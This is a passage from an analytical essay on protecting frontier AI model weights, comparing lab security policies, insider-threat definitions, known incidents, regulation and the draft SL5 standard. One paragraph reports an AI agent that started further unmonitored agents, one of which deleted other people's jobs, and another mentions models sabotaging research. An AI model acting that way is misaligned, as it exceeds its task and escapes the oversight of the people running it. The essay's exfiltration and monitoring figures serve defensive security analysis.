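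How well the argument applies to theft depends on how close the rivals are in capability. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, one protected at SL4 and the other at SL3. A state that wants such a model will probably steal from the second. The first developer has protected its own secrets at great expense, but the public is hardly any safer. Now suppose the first developer is six months ahead. For those six months, any state that wants the best model has to get past that developer's security. The argument is therefore strong for a mid-ranked developer but weak for the leader.

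An appendix to the policy partly reflects this. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If all competitors with such models have strong protection, Anthropic promises to match them, delaying development if necessary. But clear evidence about competitors will be scarce, because companies keep their strongest models secret, sometimes for months. If Anthropic were ahead but unsure of its lead, the first promise would not require it to do anything.

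A third promise in the appendix is the only one that explicitly limits cost. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard, Anthropic will try hard to match it if it can do so at comparable or lower effort or cost, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. Anthropic would therefore not have to match a rival that bought excellent security at a very high price.

Critics answer that the companies could improve their security without waiting for anyone. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the developers "could do a lot more" and should be required to, according to Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, adds that Neuberger sees a mismatch between what the companies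 say about risk and what they spend on security.

This is a good reply for measures that only require money. The collective-action argument is about pausing, and a company with tens of billions of dollars can hire more security staff without pausing anything. The reply is weaker for measures that slow research directly. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, also thinks they should be better protected. But she told Mehta this would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow the development of models. A developer that did all this alone would fall behind its competitors, as Anthropic says.

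Conditional promises also allow a standoff in which no developer has to go first, if each waits for strong evidence that the others are well protected. Anthropic hopes to avoid this by setting an example and lobbying for regulation, but it is hard to set an example of SL4 without reaching it. In the company's defence, a promise that it would abandon under pressure would not protect anyone either, and a policy that discloses the gap at least lets outsiders see it. On balance, the argument seems to justify refusing a long halt while rivals carry on, but it is a much weaker justification for leaving affordable security undone.

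### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The other two companies faced the same problem earlier, and both added provisions about rivals' conduct to their policies in 2025. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) is the closest to RAND's scale because it gives a RAND level for each threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The table compares both frameworks with Anthropic's July 2026 policy.

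| Company | What the model can do | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | help novices make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better |
| Anthropic | replace the scarce experts who could design new ones | at least ASL-3; SL4 recommended for the industry |
| Anthropic | automate AI research or double the rate of progress | research projects and monitoring; SL4 recommended for the industry |
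| Google DeepMind | give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons, severe cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation | SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | substantially speed up AI progress | SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | SL4 |
| OpenAI | reach High in any of the three areas | OpenAI's own High security standard |
| OpenAI | reach Critical in any of the three areas | no further development until OpenAI has defined a Critical standard |

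All three companies worry that their models could help novices make weapons, but they disagree on how well to protect the weights. Google DeepMind recommends only SL2, which should stop a lone professional, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 is meant to stop organised crime. Google DeepMind reasons that the people who would gain most from the models' help have few resources and are unlikely to be capable thieves. Anthropic used the same reasoning to leave out states, and Google DeepMind extends it to organised crime. In both cases, the reasoning doesn't account for capable thieves who pass the weights on. A criminal syndicate, for example, could break through SL2 protection and sell the weights to people who could never have stolen them.

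Google DeepMind is stricter about models that could automate AI research. Someone with such a model and enough computers could soon gain capabilities well beyond those covered by the other thresholds. The company therefore recommends exceptional security for these models, even though it expects this to hinder innovation substantially. None of the other thresholds in the three policies comes with as clear a statement that the security is worth its drawbacks.

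Google DeepMind presents its strongest measures as recommendations to the industry because it says they would protect society only if all the relevant companies adopted them. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it added that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This approach was also the main feature of Anthropic's rewrite a year later.

OpenAI's High standard does not correspond to a RAND level. It lists kinds of control, such as layered defences, restricted access, secure suppliers and independent audits, but not the class of attacker they should defeat. An outsider can therefore check whether OpenAI has the right kinds of control, but not whether it has enough of them. OpenAI does quantify the harm it wants to prevent, defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

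OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. In doing so, it must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, must announce the change publicly, and must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Expense is not a ground for lowering them. These conditions are tighter than Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's, since they apply after a rival has acted and require a public announcement. But the requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer demands little if that developer's are very weak.

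OpenAI's Critical threshold is the closest remaining equivalent to Anthropic's old rule, because it would require OpenAI to stop work until it knew how to protect the result. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work in August 2026 after concluding that the work could pose critical cybersecurity risks. That wording resembles the threshold, which may have prompted the pause, though OpenAI could also have paused for reasons outside its policy.

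### How well the companies are protected

In its August 2026 risk report, according to Faisal, Anthropic said that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. The scope of its current safeguards excluded sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of zero-days (unknown flaws that each get the attacker one step further in). Anthropic added that no developer of the most capable models met this standard, and that it was investing heavily to reach it.

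Excluding states made more sense in 2025 than it does now. Anthropic originally left them out because a model that had only reached the ASL-3 thresholds would not add much to their power. In November 2026, in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus, the company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what current models had done. A model that could double the pace of AI research would be valuable to any state with enough computers, so the original reason for excluding states would no longer apply.

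Under the 2025 policy, a very similar finding would have required at least protection against states. The two policies define the threshold differently, so it is not certain that Anthropic would have crossed the old one. If it had, it would have needed ASL-4 security, which it said in August it did not have. The current policy requires the research projects, the monitoring and the published reports, some of which outsiders must review. Anthropic can therefore cross its highest threshold with security that does not cover the most capable attackers and still comply with its policy.

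On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported how outsiders rated Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story that summarises the report, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify this. Mehta reports that Rosen, who was willing to be quoted by name, went slightly further, saying that neither company was fully at SL3 and that SL3 was itself well below what it would take to stop a state like China.

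Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the assessments. According to Faisal, it objected that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because an outside reviewer cannot see whether the weights sit on well-guarded machines, how many people can reach them or whether alarms work. But the objection shows at most that the rating could be too low or too high, since such a reviewer may miss some of the company's defences and may equally miss a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server.

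The dispute is over a narrow range. Anthropic has not claimed to be at SL4, and its August report excludes the attackers that SL4 is meant to stop. Anthropic's standard also leaves out some of the insiders that SL3 covers. A company that followed the policy exactly would therefore be at about SL3 or a little below, which is where the reviews reportedly put Anthropic. If that rating is right, Anthropic may have aimed for this level rather than aimed higher and failed.

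*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, also puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. It describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used access meant for an outside contractor to reach a model called Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Being able to use a model does not necessarily let an intruder copy its weights. But the group apparently did not need even one zero-day, which suggests that a developer preparing for attacks by states can still be vulnerable to much simpler methods.

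The same Reuters story gives a reason to doubt that even SL4 would be enough. It cites a New York Times report that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to break into several US government agencies, including sensitive networks of the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not verify that report either. If it is accurate, organisations with decades of experience of hostile states failed to keep out hackers tied to one. That could be an argument for spending much more on securing the weights, or for doubting that the spending would protect them. It also makes it harder to believe that a company could reach SL4 quickly just because it decided to.

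Anthropic has nevertheless shown that it will give up some research speed. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the delay was meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend). He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

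The delay gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic is willing to give up. If a lead halves in six to twelve months, a six-week delay uses up about 8 to 15 per cent of it. For the imaginary developer, whose lead was worth $2 billion, that would be roughly $150 million to $300 million. This is at least as much as the $150 million a year worth spending if the developer considered only its own interests, but well below the $750 million worth spending if it considered everyone's. The comparison is loose, since better security might last for more than a year and part of the delay was for alignment. Still, it suggests that Anthropic is considering more than its narrowest commercial interests.

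The six-week delay also complicates the collective-action argument. Anthropic slowed down alone, with no sign in either account that its rivals had to do the same. The delay doesn't contradict the argument, because it was a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended halt until SL4 is ready. But it shows that a company acting alone has many options between doing nothing and stopping altogether, and the policy leaves Anthropic to decide how far to go.

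### What the law requires

The law has so far made these policies more binding without making them much stricter. In the European Union, the main text is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it. Signatories must define a security goal stating which attackers their protections are meant to stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, and account for what the model can do now and may be able to do later.

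A March 2025 draft of the code named SL3 as the minimum, but the final version names no level. A company can meet this part of the code with a security goal well short of SL4 if it can defend its view of which attackers to expect. That may become difficult for a company that has told investors it expects AI to double the pace of its research. The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This is sensible because a thief would gain very little from stealing such a model, but it means that when one company publishes its weights, others can be relieved of their duty to guard theirs.

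California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders. The company chooses the level of protection, but the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. Such a fine is small compared with a security budget of hundreds of millions of dollars, so embarrassment and investor attention probably do more than the fines to make companies comply.

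Legally requiring developers to keep their security commitments also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer breaks the law if it commits to SL4 and falls short, but not if it only recommends SL4 to the industry. Nothing suggests that Anthropic rewrote its policy for this reason, and Anthropic says that it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. But any company that writes a framework from now on will have this incentive.

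New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They will have to report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's ordinary rule. The act does not name a security level either. Faster reporting could help the authorities respond to a theft, but only if the developer noticed it.

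Ortutay reports that Amodei has proposed a stricter law, which would block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This would restore the rule that Anthropic gave up in February 2026 and apply it to every developer the law covers. That would meet much of the collective-action objection, though developers in other countries could still train and release such models. Legislators would also have to decide what level of security each threshold requires, and the three companies have already chosen different levels despite starting from much the same fears about weapons.

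## Insider controls at Anthropic and the dispute over who is an insider

A law that tied each capability threshold to a level of security would also have to specify whether that security must stop the developer's own staff. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its ASL-3 standard had to stop, eight days before it first applied the standard to a model. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded anyone a state had recruited or coerced, and all "sophisticated insiders", whoever they worked for.

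Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request access for a limited time. All other insiders are basic insiders, and the standard still covers them. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition doesn't depend on skill. It includes a junior engineer who can request an hour on a machine running the model, but not a talented hacker in the accounts department without such access.

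### Anthropic's reasons for the exclusion

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats those safeguards) than from theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they hardly changed the risk. For models able to do entry-level research, it was mainly worried that the model itself might sabotage work inside Anthropic, which does not require a theft.

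The comparison with jailbreaks leaves out how long each problem lasts. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a plan to strengthen the company's filters within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak. Anthropic could not do this for a stolen copy, so theft could be much rarer than jailbreaks and still account for a good part of the harm. The second reason holds only if no rival wants to steal a model that can do research.

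Nine months later, Anthropic gave a different reason for the exclusion. In 2025 it had treated protection against sophisticated insiders as unnecessary, but its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, said this protection would take more investment in security than the company had yet achieved. Both explanations could be true of different models, but the second is more worrying. Anthropic's advice to the industry is also stricter than its own standard. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, notes Anthropic's recommendation that theft should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe even if malicious insiders have high levels of access.

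The timing of the change raised suspicion that Anthropic's defences met the new wording but not the old. That may be true, or the company may have been able to meet the old standard for a while with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep.

### When an outsider takes over an insider's account

The ASL-3 standard still covers criminal gangs, but a gang could steal an employee's login instead of recruiting the employee. Anthropic promises to stop the gang but not an engineer who works with the weights, and the policy does not settle which applies if the gang takes over that engineer's account. In practice, it depends on the controls. If only the engineer's honesty prevents a theft, nothing would stop a gang with full use of the account, and the exclusion written for insiders would cover some outsiders too.

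Some controls should stop a distant thief who has stolen an engineer's password without stopping the engineer. For example, Anthropic requires staff to log in with a physical security key, accepts only devices it has approved, and rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. Other controls, such as requiring a second person's approval, also restrain the engineer. The more a developer relies on the first kind, the more it depends on its staff being trustworthy.

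The number of people excluded therefore matters a good deal. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of trying to steal the weights, or of losing control of an account to someone who will. With *n* such people, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is:

*1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ*

This comes to between 0.5 and 1 per cent for 50 to 100 people, and between 18 and 26 per cent for 2,000 to 3,000. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but the two headcounts come from a public argument in late 2025 about what Anthropic's definition meant.

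### Whether cloud staff are insiders

Anthropic sells its models partly through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights run in those companies' data centres. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs a web forum where many AI safety researchers publish, argued that the weights cannot be safer than the companies that host them. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at the host companies. Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could probably extract the weights. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy.

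Habryka thought such a theft unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it at about 50 per cent, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk in the next year at about 6 per cent. Others thought even this was much too high, since a company that stole from its own customer would risk criminal charges and losing the trust its cloud business depends on. But Habryka's main complaint was that Anthropic had made a specific promise and should either keep it or openly narrow it.

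Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protection to every environment where it deployed its models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, instead thought the May change had already put Habryka's scenario outside the standard, because people at partner companies could be insiders too. The US government's cybersecurity agency uses a similarly broad definition of insiders. Karnofsky added that, for models of that ability, he was mainly worried about lone terrorists and small groups, and that keeping out most opportunistic thieves was enough.

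Habryka objected that this reading would exclude roughly 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the people he had asked had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and he expected most of the excluded people to be Anthropic's own staff. He explained that he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorised to access the weights themselves. The written definition is broader because it refers to the systems that process the weights, and a technician may be able to reach a machine without having permission to open the files on it.

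What Anthropic has to prove depends on who counts as a sophisticated insider. If data-centre staff do, Anthropic has not broken its promise, but the promise leaves out a great many people. If the term covers only people authorised to handle the weights, the promise leaves out far fewer, but Anthropic has to be able to stop a technician or executive who controls the machines without that permission. Karnofsky's impression was that it could, though he said he did not know all the details of how the company had checked its partners.

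The evidence on that point is mixed. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can log in and read a customer's data. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The design protects well against a dishonest administrator, but Habryka was thinking of people with physical access to the hardware, who are much harder to defend against. Anthropic has published a paper on what that defence would require, and he read it as a sign that ordinary data centres did not yet meet those requirements.

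Anthropic requires its cloud partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs, access approval and protection against the partners' own insiders. Even so, in its August 2026 risk report, the company listed the cloud among the reasons weights were becoming harder to protect. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's guide to that report, Anthropic was adding computing capacity from several providers whose security was not equally mature.

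Habryka seems right about the wording. The policy lists "internal employees" among the attackers it covers and defines the two kinds of insider in a footnote to that phrase, so few readers would expect the term to include an executive at Google. Anthropic seems right that a theft ordered from the top of a large cloud company is improbable. But both sides argued mostly about that scenario, and a foreign state that bribes or blackmails one technician seems a more plausible threat. Anthropic's standard excludes that case either as an insider theft involving a state, if the technician counts as an insider, or as an attack by a state targeting Anthropic specifically, if not.

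Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. When Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders again in February 2026, it still referred to systems that process the weights. Anthropic has since begun to build its own data centres, and in October 2026 it added their physical security to its public goals. Owning the buildings would make Anthropic less dependent on cloud companies' staff but give it more insiders of its own, including guards and maintenance contractors.

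### What the published controls prevent, and what they cost

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls for ASL-3, and its February 2026 report describes ten of the most notable. The table covers five that affect people who work with the weights. The third column shows whether a control also restrains an employee who seems honest and uses their own account.

| Control | What it prevents | Restrains the real account holder? | Cost to staff |
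|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second person | one person, or one stolen account, reaching the weights alone | yes | minutes for two people, plus the wait |
| Limit on outgoing data | a quick copy of a very large file | yes | little for small files, long delays for large ones |
| Approved software only | malicious programs running on staff computers | partly | a wait whenever someone needs a new tool |
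| Hourly logins | long use of a stolen session | no | a few minutes a day |
| Central logging | a theft that nobody notices | yes, if someone acts on the alert | little time, some privacy |

To access the weights, an Anthropic employee has to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get permission from a second person, which expires automatically. Suppose 200 researchers each make two requests a day, and each request takes ten minutes of the researcher's time and five of the approver's. The company would lose 100 hours a day, or the work of about twelve people. Even if each of them cost $1 million a year, the total would be less than 2 per cent of the $750 million a year that the imaginary developer could justify spending. The delay is probably a bigger problem, because an experiment may stall until the approver answers. Approvers who see dozens of routine requests a day may also stop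 reading them carefully.

The limit on outgoing data gives more protection for its cost. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, two terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits, would take about 4.4 hours to transfer, so a thief could finish overnight. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take about 18.5 days, and the thief would have to go unnoticed the whole time.

How much the limit helps depends on how well the company monitors transfers. If it has a 20 per cent chance of catching a transfer on any given day, it would miss the fast transfer 96 per cent of the time and the slow one less than 2 per cent of the time. If the daily chance is only 2 per cent, it would still miss the slow transfer about 69 per cent of the time. A company that pays for the limit but not for good monitoring gets only a small part of the benefit.

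Honest users of a model would hardly notice the limit, because text is much smaller than weights. At about four bytes per token, a 10-megabit connection could carry roughly 300,000 tokens of answers a second. Researchers who move weights and large datasets between sites would notice it at once. This may explain why the experts RAND consulted disagreed so sharply about whether the measure would harm legitimate work. Anthropic called its own version preliminary in 2025 and expected to tighten the limits over time. Preparing the limits had already helped Anthropic in another way, because it first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

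The other controls take less time. If an engineer logs in every hour and each login takes 30 seconds, the logins take four minutes of an eight-hour day, or less than 1 per cent. Anthropic also requires extra reviews of changes to its most sensitive code, but it uses Claude to help with routine ones and says that the measures have not significantly slowed its engineers. The list of approved software blocks less sophisticated malware, and it mostly burdens the people who maintain it and anyone who needs an unusual tool in a hurry.

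Logging takes almost none of a researcher's time, but it protects only the activity it covers. Mowshowitz describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee, whose use of AI the company was not monitoring, gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other unmonitored agents, and one of them deleted other people's jobs, which is how the company found out. Anthropic said it was improving its monitoring, which still did not cover all employees or all work on such clusters. It aims to be logging all critical development work by January 2027, and to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people as well as models.

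Outsiders cannot tell how completely any of these controls work, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten notable controls in the August 2026 report and did not identify which six. Redacting them is reasonable, since the caveats would help a thief, but it makes a published list of controls weak evidence of how well they would stop a theft.

The effect of much stricter controls on productivity is less clear. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years. It has since built prototype environments and run real workloads in them, mainly to measure how much productivity it would lose. By October it planned to start running models for users in isolated environments soon. Isolation should be easier there than in research because a machine that only answers requests has little to send out besides its answers. A data limit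 is easier there for the same reason.

### Known insider cases

The best-documented insider cases at AI companies involve designs, documents and access to models, not stolen weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. He began copying files in May 2022, and Google did not notice until December 2023. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

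In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, for allegedly taking confidential information about its Grok models. A federal judge temporarily barred the engineer from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Judges make such orders to prevent harm while a case continues, so this one did not establish that the accusation was true.

Anthropic's own case involved people it did not employ. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors had obtained an API key, a code that lets software use a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the contractors worked for firms that label training data, and they used the key to reach models outside their assigned work. They had access to one of these, Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models,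 for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took weights or customer data.

The press reported a breach of Mythos Preview in the same month. It may be the same incident or a separate one, but either way the access came through a supplier. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes the breach to members of an online forum, one of whom worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

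The two leaks of weights that RAND knew of in 2024 also seem to have started with people the developer did not employ. Meta had already shared its model with approved outside researchers when a copy appeared online, and Mistral blamed an employee of one of its customers. Neither company was guarding the model as closely as developers now guard their best ones. Still, these cases suggest that a developer should worry about everyone it gives access to, including people it does not employ.

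### What a handful of cases can show

So few cases do not show that insider theft of weights is rare enough to ignore. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in *N* trials, its true rate is probably (with 95 per cent confidence) below 3/*N*. Suppose that 5,000 people across all the leading developers had access to closely guarded weights for three years, and that none of them stole any. Over those 15,000 person-years, the rate would probably be below 1 in 5,000 per person per year. That record would be consistent with a negligible risk, but also with a rate just under this limit, at which a company with 2,500 such people would face a 39 per cent chance of a theft each year.

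The rule also assumes that every theft becomes known. Google took 19 months to notice Ding's copying, and Anthropic learned about the API key only through a tip. A company that discovers a theft may prefer to settle it quietly, because a lawsuit would reveal the weakness to customers and investors. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and there is no good way to estimate the true number.

The cases are more useful as evidence of how insiders get caught. Ding took files that were tiny compared with a set of weights, and he took them over a long period, so a limit on outgoing data would have done little to stop him. The same limit would seriously hinder someone copying terabytes. The cases are also evidence about motive, since people took, or allegedly took, things they could use in another job or at another company. Few employees could do much with a set of weights unless they had a buyer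 with a data centre, which may keep the number of attempts low. But Anthropic expects theft to become more tempting as it closes off other ways of getting at its models, such as training a copy on their answers.

### The cost of vetting and compartments

To protect against sophisticated insiders, a developer could vet its staff more thoroughly or divide up the work so that each person has access to less. The most obvious place to improve vetting is where it has been weakest, at outside firms. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people at such firms had access to Anthropic's models without the filters against biological weapons, and that Anthropic left the vetting to the firms. Anthropic has acknowledged that, before April 2026, a hostile person could probably have got a job at one of them. These workers could use the models but not copy them, so vetting them better would do more to prevent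 misuse than theft.

Vetting employees who can reach the weights is difficult because so few of them are likely to be thieves. Suppose that one of 2,500 people is planning a theft. An investigation that catches nine thieves out of ten and wrongly flags one honest person in twenty would be remarkably accurate, but it would still flag about 125 innocent people. Each flagged person would have less than a 1 in 100 chance of being the thief. The company would then have to investigate them all further, restrict their work or let them go. Each option would be expensive, and some of the innocent people would quit.

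Nationality is a very poor warning sign of theft, because almost everyone it singles out is innocent, and it would miss anyone whom a state or competitor had recruited from another background. But Ding is a Chinese citizen, and a company worried about China might use nationality anyway, so suspicion would probably fall unevenly. The US Department of Justice ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in 2022, after critics complained that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. AI developers in the United States rely heavily on researchers born abroad, many of them in China. If strict vetting drove some of these researchers to a competitor, they would take with them knowledge that the vetting was meant to protect.

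Compartments avoid some of this because they apply to everyone and do not require a judgement about anyone's loyalty. They also make account theft less damaging, since each account gives access to less. They slow research, but for weights a developer can avoid much of the delay by having staff work through interfaces that resist copying.

Tighter controls could also reduce dissent inside the company. Employees are often the first to notice a weak safeguard or a misleading claim about safety, but fewer of them can do so when information is compartmentalised. Monitoring may discourage the rest from speaking up. A researcher who gathers documents for a regulator can look much like one who gathers them for a competitor, especially to an automated system that searches for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic also removed a useful check when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard. While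 the standard covered them, an engineer who worked with the weights and saw a way to steal a copy could complain that the company was breaking its policy.

Anthropic has kept some of this openness. It gives all full-time employees the unredacted version of its security roadmap, and its 2025 policy promised summaries of its safety reports to staff with regular clearance and nearly complete versions to a smaller group. A developer could go further by setting very strict limits on who can copy a model and very few on who can read and criticise the case for its safety.

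## The Security Level 5 standard and the cost of the highest protection

The strictest published limits on copying a model are in a draft standard for SL5, the level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want each developer to be able to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to, but they do not ask developers to adopt it now.

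The task force's core team worked with about 100 technical specialists from AI developers, government and data-centre companies, and took advice from senior security executives. Named contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's Jason Clinton and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though they may not all endorse the text. The task force therefore had a good idea of what developers would accept, but some of its advisers work for companies that would have to pay to meet the standard.

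### What the standard adds to existing rules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which high-security organisations usually use. Many of its entries have blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as which authorisation people need to enter unescorted. The SL5 standard is an overlay, which keeps the catalogue's text, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance. An organisation that already uses the catalogue can therefore see exactly what SL5 would change.

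The overlay covers 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families, such as physical protection and supply chains. SL5 requires all 43, plus most of the controls that governments already use for secret systems. The overlay is not an official standard, and NIST has a separate project to write its own overlays for AI systems.

### Buildings, networks, chips and people

Under the draft, any computer with a network path to the protected models must be in a Red Zone, a sealed space built to the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form one soundproof barrier, normally without windows. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that electronic equipment gives off, which a spy outside could use to reconstruct data. People enter through two interlocking doors, which stop anyone from slipping in behind someone else, and may not bring in wireless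 devices. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. These rules apply to offices as well as data centres, so a developer would have to rebuild any office where researchers use the protected network.

That network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights sit in a compartment called a Weight Enclave, where hardware caps how fast data can leave. Developers already use such caps, but the SL5 cap has to be low enough to make theft impractical even if nobody notices it. At half a megabit per second, for example, stealing two terabytes would take just over a year.

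A cap that low could hinder the work SL5 is mainly for. The drafters have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, whose models would write enormous amounts of text and code. Half a megabit per second carries about 16,000 tokens a second. Ten thousand AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each would produce about 32 times as much. A cap high enough to let all of that out would also let a thief copy the weights in less than 12 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the models' reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only results, or high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. They acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave.

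Each enclave must also be in a single building. Staff would have to carry any larger amount of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might rule out training one model across several sites.

The hardware controls concern accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. An ordinary computer, the host, feeds each accelerator its work, and an attacker who takes over the host may be able to read the accelerator's memory. The standard requires the accelerator itself to block this access. It must receive the weights encrypted, decrypt them internally, and encrypt whatever it sends back. It must also run only code with an approved digital signature. Current chips do not meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies partly on the host's processor for its isolation, and chipmakers generally do not claim that their chips resist physical attack. An attacker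 might also extract the weights by chaining several approved operations together, and current designs have no mechanism to prevent this.

The standard assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels. All staff complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and for the top two levels the company also interviews them and their referees. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. A private company can use only sources legally open to it, and the drafters are unsure whether that is enough against a foreign intelligence service. They have also not settled how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or whether the monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois. These gaps are serious because the industry employs many foreigners and has much of its staff in California.

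### Paying now to keep the choice open

All of these measures, including buildings and vetting programmes, take years to prepare. A developer can't add memory isolation to a finished chip, so it has to persuade the chipmaker to include it during design. The first version of the standard therefore covers only work that developers must plan years ahead. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value, and it can justify early work even if the developer will probably never need the result.

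The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that a major state is making a developer's models a top target, and the developer will learn in two years whether it is. SL5 costs $10 billion, with $1 billion going to slow work that takes two years and $9 billion to work that takes six months. If the state does target the developer, each year without SL5 carries a 40 per cent chance of a theft that costs $15 billion, which is an expected loss of $6 billion. For simplicity, suppose also that SL5 stops every theft and that the interest rate is zero.

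| Plan | Cost in the first two years | Further cost if the developer needs SL5 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | nothing | $10 billion to build, $15 billion in expected losses over 2.5 years | $5 billion |
| Do the slow work now | $1 billion | $9 billion to finish, $3 billion in expected losses over six months | $3.4 billion |
| Build everything now | $10 billion | nothing | $10 billion |

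If the chance of needing SL5 is 1 in 5, doing the slow work now is the cheapest plan, even though there is a 4 in 5 chance of wasting the $1 billion it costs. It remains the cheapest for any chance between about 1 in 13 and 3 in 4. The early work could well cost more than a tenth of the total, because construction is one of the slow items. At a 1 in 5 chance, it would still be better than waiting as long as it cost less than $3 billion.

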